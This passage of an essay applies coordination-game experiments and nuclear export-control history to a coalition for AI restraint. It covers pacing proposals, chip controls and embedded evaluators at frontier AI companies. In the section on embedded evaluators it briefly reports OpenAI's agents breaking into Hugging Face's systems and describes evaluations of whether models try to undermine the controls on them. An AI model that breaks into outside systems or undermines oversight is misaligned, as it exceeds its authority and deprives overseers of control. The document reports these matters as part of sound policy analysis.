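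After they join, the reluctant states can't lower the target without the founders' consent. Under simple majority voting, the last three to join could outvote the first two and lower it to 6 percent. Starting small therefore protects the agreement only if newcomers want to join and the rules protect the founders' terms.

In Weber's sessions, slow growth reduced the players' doubts about one another. The states in the example have no such doubts, and slow growth works there because it gives the keenest states control over the terms. Evidence for one mechanism is therefore not evidence for the other, though a real coalition could benefit from both.

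Downs and colleagues tested their argument against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The sample is small, and governments chose how each agreement would begin. They may start small when they already expect to agree on demanding terms, in which case small beginnings and deep cooperation would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Gilligan (2004) doubts that the trade-off is general. In his model, it arises when all members must adopt the same policy and disappears when each can have its own. Some agreements were broad from the start. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons.

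His answer fits the ozone layer, which responds to total emissions. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the deep early cuts by rich countries still helped everyone. His answer works badly for a weakest-link problem. If the owners of Anarchia let Carl build to a lower height, they can all sign the agreement, but it protects the island only up to Carl's height.

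Starting small also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will stay deep. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, points out that a trade-off absent at the founding can appear as members join. Trade data are consistent with this. Both bodies increased their members' trade most when they were smallest, and the effect shrank as they grew until it was no longer statistically significant.

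That is a warning for any growing coalition, but we can't tell from the data whether the larger membership caused it. The GATT required less of many of the developing countries that joined later, so the new members differed from the founders in more than when they joined. We also don't know how the GATT would have done if all its members had joined at the start.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for exporting nuclear materials and technology, looks more like a weakest-link case. A country that wants a sensitive item needs only one willing seller, so the least strict supplier largely determines how well the controls work.

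India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven governments began meeting in London to agree on export rules: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The group had grown to 15 by 1978, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its guidelines as document INFCIRC/254. The members then held no plenary meeting until 1991, when 26 governments met in The Hague. Serbia became the group's 48th participant in 2013.

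On average the group added a little over one member a year, but it more than doubled in its first three years. Its rules became stricter as it grew. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program, the members extended controls to goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses and agreed to require most customers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on the imported items. So a regime can begin with a few members, grow severalfold and later adopt stricter rules for everyone.

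It doesn't follow that slow growth made this possible. Weber assigned his first two players by number. The seven founders were included because they were, or could become, important suppliers, and India's nuclear test had just given them all the same reason to worry. France hadn't even joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but controls that left out such a large supplier would have been much less useful. A core group chosen for importance may behave quite differently from one chosen for trustworthiness.

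Later members weren't a random sample either. The group admits governments by consensus and considers whether an applicant already follows the guidelines. Applicants therefore have to choose something like a 7 before they join, whereas Weber's entrants made their first choice on entering. Screening may be a good way to protect a group, but the newcomers' good behavior then doesn't show that the group's record persuaded them.

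Export controls also give suppliers an incentive to defect that the minimum-effort game lacks. A supplier who sells while all the others refuse may win the whole contract, so even a government that fully trusts the rest can gain by selling. If the group has held together anyway, fear of proliferation, pressure from powerful members and the wish to keep trading with them may explain more of its success than confidence that the others will refuse.

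In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make the largest exception to their rules. They exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, which joined in 2004, later supplied Pakistan with more reactors and argued that an agreement made before it joined covered them. In the laboratory, the doubt is usually about newcomers, but here a founder asked for the lower standard, and the consensus rule didn't prevent it.

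To estimate how much starting small contributed, we would need similar groups of suppliers that started at full size, and none exist. We would also need to know about small groups of governments that tried to agree on export rules and gave up, but such groups are much less likely to have left public documents.

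## Is AI restraint a minimum-effort game?

AI restraint here means a shared commitment to hold back specified AI development or deployment. Before applying the laboratory results to it, we need to know whether it resembles the 1990 minimum-effort game, in which players who trust one another can't gain by breaking ranks, or nuclear supply, in which suppliers can gain by doing so even if they trust one another.

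AI restraint is a minimum-effort game if the least restrained developer sets the level of safety for everyone and each developer would hold back if it were sure that all the others would. In that case, developers who want a safer outcome mainly need to trust one another. If a developer wouldn't hold back even when sure of the others, more trust won't help.

### When defecting pays

Suppose a player in the 1990 game also gains *g* cents for each step their number is below the lowest number anyone else chose. For an AI company, *g* could stand for the customers and investors it wins by holding back less than its rivals.

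If everyone else is at 7, a player who drops one step saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum falls. Each step down therefore loses the player 10 cents, before adding the gain *g*. Everyone choosing 7 remains the efficient equilibrium as long as *g* is at most 10 cents. Above that, a player does best by choosing 1, whatever the others choose. Everyone would still earn 130 cents if all chose 7 and only 70 if all chose 1, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma with seven effort levels.

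The table shows how the gain affects the choice between 7 and 1 in a group of eight. As before, it assumes that the others decide independently, and that either all of them choose 7 or at least one chooses 1.

| Gain per step below the others (cents) | Earnings from choosing 1 when all others choose 7 | Chance needed that all others choose 7 | Trust needed in each of seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
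| **0** | 70 | 50% | 0.91 |
| **5** | 100 | 67% | 0.94 |
| **8** | 118 | 83% | 0.97 |
| **10** | 130 | 100% | 1.00 |
| **15** | 160 | 7 is never the better choice | – |

Even a gain of less than 10 cents makes coordination harder. At 8 cents, a player in a pair must be 83 percent sure of the other player, about as sure as a member of a group of five must be of each other member in the original game. A little rivalry therefore has much the same effect as adding players.

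For some safety measures, the gain from skipping them may be close to zero. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That argument covers only rules, and a deliberate slowdown would presumably affect the race much more.

The gain can even be negative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this with approval but worries that recruits may name a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. A practice that attracts recruits can spread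 without any agreement, but that doesn't mean companies will compete to be slow.

### Whose restraint counts?

AI restraint covers several activities, and the least restrained developer matters more for some than for others. The table sorts these activities by how each kind of harm would come about, which is a matter of judgment.

| Kind of restraint | Whose restraint sets the level of safety | Would a developer still hold back if all others did? |
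|---|---|---|
| **Security of model weights** | The least secure developer with a dangerous model | Probably, since theft also hurts the owner |
| **Limits on dangerous training runs** | The least restrained developer with enough computing power | Only if it fears the danger more than it values the lead |
| **Shared evaluations** | A few leaders for inventing tests, the total for reporting incidents, the laxest developer for acting on results | Probably for tests, less surely for reports that embarrass it |
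| **General slowdown** | A few leaders at first, then the fastest of the rest | Doubtful, since the slower company may lose business every week |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy, so good security at other companies doesn't make up for poor security at one with an equally dangerous model. Caparrós and colleagues include cyber security standards among their real-world examples of weakest-link problems. Weight security is the easiest of the four to sustain because a company also has its own reasons to protect its weights.

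Training runs fit the weakest-link pattern if a single system could cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this with two competing firms. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it. The risk depends on the highest capability, and therefore on the lowest restraint. The group that has to coordinate excludes developers without the computing power for such a run, so it is much smaller than the AI industry.

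Evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) are more mixed. Inventing tests is closer to a best-shot good, because every company can use a test that one of them invents. Each reported incident adds to what everyone knows. But if one company ignores a bad test result and releases the model anyway, the others' caution may not contain the harm.

A general slowdown is the hardest to classify. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress at the frontier. If he is right, they could slow it by themselves until another developer caught up, and then the fastest remaining developer would set the pace. Other harms, such as job losses or routine cybercrime, probably grow with the total amount of AI in use, so each company's restraint helps a little whatever the others do.

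The least restrained developer may also be in another country. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if frontier AI is as risky as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies.

### A trust dilemma or a race to win?

Writers on AI competition disagree mostly about whether a developer or state would still race if it were sure its rivals would hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is so dangerous that the states in it face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, as in a minimum-effort game with two effort levels.

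*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) is the best choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises several risks and makes the rival more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize. If these points are right, the gain from defecting is smaller than it looks and may not last.

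*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its dilemmas, two rival states have autonomous weapons, and a state that accelerates while the other keeps to a limit gains a decisive edge in the air.

A third possibility is that the players would rather all race than all hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In each round, a player earns 2 if both develop unsafely, 1 if both develop safely, 2.4 for developing unsafely alone and 0.6 for developing safely alone. Two players who consider only the current round would both develop unsafely and prefer that to both developing safely, which game theorists call deadlock.

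The danger builds up over the whole race, however. Two players who always play safe expect to earn 59 each. If both always play unsafe, each expects 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping a disaster that wipes out their earnings. They are better off both playing safe if the chance of disaster is above 9 in 68, or about 13 percent. Playing unsafe still earns more in any single round, so above that threshold the deadlock becomes a dilemma.

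The size of the danger plays a similar role in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They compare both firms always developing at full speed with a pattern they call pacing. Under pacing, a firm in the lead may wait for safety research and its rival to catch up, and firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance no faster than the research does. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end for both.

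When the risk is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so profit-seeking firms won't pace permanently. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms generally prefer pacing. Only this case resembles a minimum-effort game. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

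In one of their numerical examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers it, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The middle region then covers risks from 0.5 to 1 per unit of the model's time, so the figures don't translate into yearly odds. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

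Pacing also depends on whether firms can see each other's progress. If a rival notices a defection at once and starts racing too, the defector gains little. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. When risk is intermediate and stays below a fixed ceiling, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Secrecy raises the gain from defecting, and a long enough delay can turn a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

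"Who gets to set AI's speed?" in *The New Indian Express* gives two precedents from arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because, unlike atmospheric tests, they couldn't be detected from a distance. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

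The article also summarizes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that has four outcomes. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. Only the third is a minimum-effort problem. In the fourth, the laggard would race even if it were sure of the leader's restraint. According to the article, this situation ends if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

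People race from fear as well as ambition, so talk of a race doesn't show which game the speaker has in mind. A state that races only because it fears being left behind would stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped, but a state that wants the lead for its own sake would see the rival's pause as an opportunity.

### What companies and governments said in September 2026

In their July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies say that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

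On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop training them. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

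Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

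We would expect these responses from players in a minimum-effort game who want the others to move with them. They are weak evidence that AI restraint is such a game, because people in a prisoner's dilemma would also say that they want everyone to cooperate. The respondents' immediate commitments were to the least demanding step. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Matching a laxer rival is the best reply in both games, so this provision doesn't help us tell them apart. We would learn more from what a company did when its rivals had verifiably slowed down.

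David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that companies worried about their models could slow down without anyone's permission. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also reports his argument that they have a selfish reason to do so, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. He is right about harms that a company's own products cause. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten its security. But if the danger comes from whichever model is most advanced, a company that slows down alone bears the loss while a rival takes the lead.

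Amodei doesn't seem to think trust would be enough for every company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily." The article objects that such rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors. If a slowdown does work like a cartel, that is another reason to expect cheating, since cartel members usually gain by undercutting the cartel.

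Competition law is another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that companies fear antitrust scrutiny if they cooperate on safety, and Amodei's second step would need an antitrust exemption. Without one, companies that can't discuss their pace are closer to the 1990 players, who couldn't communicate, than to Fehr's groups with free messages.

Trump rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins." He also dismissed warnings about AI as concerning "things that won't happen," and later called them a hoax. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Trump's remark about winning treats AI as a prize, while Bessent's expresses fear of losing it. Trump's dismissal of the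 danger matters more, because a government that sees no danger has little reason to want mutual restraint.

In the laboratory, all the players know the payoff table and know that the others know it. With AI restraint, the parties disagree about the payoffs. One may think it is in a minimum-effort game while the other acts as if it were in a race, and assurances from the first won't persuade the second.

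China's position behind the US makes this harder. Amodei says that coordinated pacing could buy time without giving up America's lead, and Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI. China would therefore be asked to hold back while staying behind. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. In the 1990 game, all players earn the same if they all choose 7, but a pact that preserves one country's lead gives the country behind a reason to break it.

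### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Even parties who agree that there is a danger may not know how much restraint would prevent it. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested the effect of this uncertainty in the Vienna experiment with pledges described earlier. Some groups of ten knew that they needed 15 tokens from each member to avoid losing money. The others knew only that this threshold was a whole number from 14 to 16, or from 10 to 20, with each number equally likely.

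In half the conditions, the lowest contribution had to reach the threshold, and in the other half, the group's total had to reach ten times that threshold. The table gives the average chance of avoiding the loss after members exchanged pledges.

| What had to reach the threshold | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The lowest contribution** | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| **The total** | 60% | 74% | 50% |

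Uncertainty about the threshold greatly reduced success when the lowest contribution counted. With each group as one observation, the success rate was significantly lower with the narrow range (p = 0.03) and the wide range (p < 0.001) than with a known threshold. When the total counted, the differences could easily be due to chance. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had earlier found that uncertainty cut success from 80 percent to 7 percent when the total counted. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their players mostly kept their pledges and the earlier players didn't.

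The average contribution in the weakest-link groups was about the same whether or not players knew the threshold, and the failures came from a few people. When players knew the threshold, 99 percent gave at least 15 tokens. When it could fall anywhere in a wide range, 17 percent gave less than 15 and 5 percent gave nothing. If each person has a 5 percent chance of giving nothing, 40 percent of groups of ten will include someone who does. In the experiment, 40 percent of groups had a member who gave less than 10 tokens, which made losing certain.

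Pledges raised the success rate from 30 to 90 percent when the threshold was known, but only from 2 to 15 percent when it could fall anywhere in a wide range. With the wide range, everyone contributing the same amount was an equilibrium for zero and for any amount from 10 to 20. The most common pledge was 20, which would have removed all risk, but the most common contribution was 15.

AI developers know less than these students, who knew the range, the odds and the size of the loss. Nobody can say how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous, and some parties deny that any such point is near. If AI safety depends on the least cautious developer, we should expect honest disagreement about the threshold to do as much damage as bad faith, because the developer with the most optimistic estimate determines how safe everyone is.

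A definite limit might help even if it was somewhat arbitrary. If all ten members of a group with the wide range had given 15 tokens, they would have avoided the loss 55 percent of the time, compared with the 15 percent that groups achieved. Giving 20 would have made them safe. Carlsson and colleagues didn't test whether groups would follow a recommended number when the real threshold was unknown. A limit on AI training could also prove too lax even if everyone complied, a risk that giving 20 tokens didn't carry.

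## What does the evidence imply for growing an AI restraint coalition from a core club?

People waiting to join Weber's groups earned a fixed amount and couldn't lower the minimum until they entered. A developer outside an AI restraint club can still build the system its members have agreed not to build. A core club therefore faces a risk that Weber's pairs didn't, and the risk is greatest at the beginning, when most developers are still outside.

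### What an outsider costs the members

Suppose three members all choose 7 under the 1990 payoffs. If only members' choices count, each earns 130 cents. If an outsider who chooses 1 also counts, each member earns 10 cents, which is 60 cents less than they would have earned by choosing 1, and their restraint protects nobody. The outsider earns 70 cents whether or not the club exists.

A more careful outsider does less damage, but members still earn more by lowering their effort to match. If the outsider chooses 4, a member who stays at 7 earns 70 cents and a member who drops to 4 earns 100.

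The club can remove its members' doubts about one another. The table assumes a club of three, each certain that the other two will choose 7. For each total group size, it shows how likely each outsider must be to choose 7 before a member does better with 7 than with 1, and the equivalent figure for a group of that size with no club.

| Outsiders who can lower the minimum | Trust needed in each outsider, with a club of three | Trust needed in each other player, without a club |
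|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0.71 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| **2** | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| **5** | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| **9** | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A core club makes a large difference when only one developer is outside it, but almost none when nine are, as with a club of three among twelve developers.

The outsider problem also weakens the case for growing slowly. In Weber's sessions, each new entrant was one more person who could lower the minimum, so the incumbents were safer before each entry. But an AI developer can lower the minimum before it joins, so admitting it adds no new weak link, and delaying its admission only prolongs the members' exposure. Admission may also remove a weak link if membership makes the developer more careful.

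The 1990 payoffs probably overstate how much a single outsider can undo. Suppose instead that each of four developers has an independent 10 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that reaches everyone, unless it holds back. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 34 percent if none of them holds back and 10 percent if three do. The three reduce the risk for everyone, although only they give anything up. How much a partial club achieves therefore depends on whether the outsider would almost certainly cause the harm or only might, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for advanced AI.

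### When a small core could work

The outsider problem disappears if the core already contains every actor able to cause the harm. Few developers have enough computing power for a dangerous training run, but that number will probably grow. If such a run takes a fixed amount of computing power and an outsider's supply doubles every year, an outsider that has a thirty-second of the required amount today will have all of it in five years.

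Growing computing power also weakens restraint between members. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries' computing power keeps growing while they comply with the pause. If the country that is behind then resumes work in secret, it reaches the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start of the pause, even though the gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

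As a rough calculation, suppose that when the pause begins, the trailing country would need two years to catch up. Suppose also that its speed is proportional to its computing power, which doubles every year. After two years of pause, it would need six months. After five years, the length of the pause in Plan A, it would need about three weeks, and the other country would have at most that long to notice and respond. So a core with the right members would need faster and faster inspections to stay as safe as it was at its founding.

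Members could also reward themselves for holding back, with an extra benefit that only members who choose 7 receive. While somebody outside the club still chooses 1, a member earns 10 cents plus the benefit by choosing 7, or 70 cents by leaving and choosing 1. The benefit must therefore exceed 60 cents for staying to earn more than leaving.

The last outsider needs a smaller benefit to join. If everyone else has joined and chosen 7, it would earn 130 cents plus the benefit by joining. By staying out at 1, it would earn 70 cents plus whatever it gains by being less restrained than its rivals. If that gain is 15 cents for each step below 7, the amount that turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, it would earn 160 cents by staying out, so it would join for a benefit of more than 30 cents. The club therefore has to offer the largest benefit at the start, when it has the fewest members to provide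 it.

Amodei proposed a club with such benefits in a June 2026 essay. According to Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, democracies would coordinate on AI development, chip access, export controls, safety standards and defensive uses of AI. Chips and market access work as members-only benefits, because members lose only some sales by denying them to outsiders. Members do better to give safety tests away, because an outsider without a good test is more likely to release something dangerous, which would harm members too. Incident reports fall in between, because some contain details that would help an attacker.

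Weber's results apply most directly when everything the club produces stays inside it. For example, if several companies report security incidents to one another in confidence, one member who leaks the reports could ruin the arrangement for everyone, but a company that never joined does it no harm. Such a club could sensibly start with two companies and admit others one at a time, after each newcomer has seen how the existing members behave.

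The remaining option is to slow outsiders down. On November 16, 2026, the US government announced that exporters need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

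A core of the United States and China could use such controls against third parties, and together they would hold most of the supply. But the US now uses these controls against China, the country whose membership matters most. This may slow China, and it may also persuade Chinese leaders that any joint restraint is meant to keep their country behind. Controls make more sense against countries the club can do without.

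### Two countries, a group of allies or everyone?

The plans with the smallest starting group begin with the United States and China. In the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the two lead a coalition of states and are the first members of its governing Executive Council, which can later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The draft keeps the council small on the grounds that no agreement would work without these two countries, and that an agreement with few parties can respond and adapt more easily.

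*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a broader starting group of 33 states, made up of China and all the members of NATO. The remaining states would have much less ability to develop frontier AI, but not a negligible amount. Since the danger would reach all of humanity, the signatories would be expected to press the others to join.

It also describes an arrangement from earlier proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. The most cautious member would then set the level of restraint. In the clubs that Caparrós and colleagues tested, the lowest proposal applied to everyone, which protected each member's sovereignty but let the least willing member set the level. A state that expected to be the least cautious would have little reason to sign a shared-key agreement,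 and any state might worry that another would withhold its key to extract concessions on something else.

Amodei's coalition would exclude China. He expects advanced AI to become a source of military and economic power, and he wants democracies to hold that power. Amadori, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that a coalition of democracies trying to get ahead would still be in a race where everybody has to cut corners. He wants the development of powerful AI restricted globally, not just its deployment. The numbers above support his position if one outsider can cause the harm, but they don't settle the matter if the greater danger is that an authoritarian government gets the technology first. In that case, Amodei and Amadori disagree about what counts as the bad outcome.

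Supporters of a US–China AI deal often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. The blog Continuations argues that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, yet helped to build a verification system for nuclear non-proliferation that has lasted more than fifty years. The precedent is more encouraging about inspection than about membership, because France and China, both nuclear powers, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The treaty was still worth having, since one more nuclear power makes the world more dangerous without canceling the restraint of all the others. An AI treaty could tolerate such gaps only if a country that stayed out likewise didn't cancel the restraint of the others.

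If a coalition has to start with everyone, any holdout can block it. When the players in Innsbruck risked earning nothing, they almost never confirmed a club with somebody missing. Treaties can include the same safeguard. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it still isn't in force.

A shorter list would make this more practical for AI. States could agree now on limits that bind nobody until the few countries able to train the most dangerous systems have all ratified. None of those countries would be restrained while a capable rival stayed out, and smaller states could join later without delaying the start. This arrangement is closer to the Innsbruck clubs than to Weber's growing groups, and it would work only while the list of capable countries stays short.

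### How the laboratory conditions translate

Each feature of the growth experiments has an equivalent in a coalition, but its value depends on whether outsiders can still cause the harm.

| Condition in the experiments | If only members can cause the harm | If outsiders can cause it too |
|---|---|---|
| **Small start** | Reduces doubt | Works only if the core includes every capable actor |
| **Record that entrants can see** | Helps | Helps |
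| **One entrant at a time** | Protects the members | Leaves other developers unrestrained for longer |
| **Pause after each entry** | Gives time to check the newcomer | Gives outsiders time to advance |
| **Entry test** | Keeps out likely defectors | Keeps out those who most need limits |

Pairs did well in the laboratory partly because each player could often work out what the other had done. Two rival powers can't see each other's training runs this easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which states have shut down a dangerous AI system and see it as a warning of worse to come. Ideally everyone would stop, but the US and Chinese governments each worry that the other will keep racing. Having only two parties doesn't help much until they can inspect each other. Under Plan A, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors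 would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

A pair could also begin with modest commitments. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, said of agricultural trade that starting with something relatively easy could build mutual trust. The Beijing groups whose stakes rose gradually succeeded, which is a reason to add intermediate steps. If two countries warn each other about accidents, each learns that the other will send warnings, but that is weak evidence that the other would give up a training run. Limiting one narrow type of run would be a more informative next step.

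Admitting members one at a time makes less sense when a developer waiting to join is already a danger. But new members can also do damage, by voting to weaken the terms or by passing on what inspectors have found. Under the draft treaty, states can join the coalition and accept its limits while the council that runs it stays small, although the treaty doesn't present this as a solution to the problem. A club could therefore extend its limits to new states as fast as they accept them, and add voting members slowly.

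The same distinction applies to entry tests. An applicant that fails a test still has its data centers, so turning it away does nothing to restrain it. Salmon and Weber's quiz worked in a game where those who failed stayed in another group and couldn't lower the better group's results. An AI club would do better to use tests to decide who gets chips, confidential reports or a vote, and to accept a promise of restraint from anyone willing to let inspectors check it.

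### A record that outsiders can believe

Weber's informed entrants and incumbents all saw the group's minima on the same board. Weber notes that he could have reported results by private message in some sessions, but players would then not have had common knowledge of them. Confidential inspection reports, which governments and companies often prefer, would have the same drawback.

AI companies have no such board. The nearest equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to the finished model isn't enough. For example, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Apollo Research, tests of the finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier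 in development.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

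OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

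Several researchers said that this fell short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of all four but calls the terms a retreat from the promised employee-like access.

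The terms of an assessment affect what outsiders can learn from it. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These rights may matter more than the amount of access, because they let readers see where the gaps are and allow for them. The companies still choose their own assessors, though, whereas Weber computed the minimum himself and had no stake in it.

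In pairs, a player who kept choosing 7 sometimes led a more cautious partner to raise their effort. Similarly, Anthropic has offered more access than OpenAI, and OpenAI may follow if Anthropic's reports prove useful and don't harm Anthropic. The experiments are only a loose guide here, because a company can gain from allowing inspection even if its rival doesn't. OpenAI was also under other pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over alleged losses of control, and that OpenAI linked the assessments to an accord it had signed at the White House.

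The larger limitation is that the evaluators look for dangerous behavior in models and weaknesses in safeguards, so other companies learn little about whether a rival has slowed down. METR now works with both companies and could in principle check that they keep to a training limit, but the companies would first have to agree on one.

### How long would it take?

Weber's groups reached twelve members in period 18 or 19. The implication for a coalition depends on how long it takes to produce one reliable result that everybody can see. OpenAI made its pledge on September 12, 2026, and Apollo Research's team began a four-month assessment after November 16, so this one result can hardly appear before the middle of March 2027, six months after the pledge.

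If each period lasts six months, a pair that follows Weber's schedule takes about nine years to grow to twelve. If it starts in 2029, the year of the agreement in Plan A, it has about six members in 2035, when the pause should begin, and reaches twelve in 2038. Growing to twelve would take about four and a half years with quarterly results and eighteen months with monthly results.

Shortening the periods therefore saves more time than skipping a few pauses. Evaluators based permanently in a company could report every month, which a new team can't do if it has to negotiate access for each project. Faster checks would also help against secret work during a pause, as computing power grows. But reports that come too quickly may be too shallow to show anything, and an entrant learns little from a record that inspectors had no time to check.

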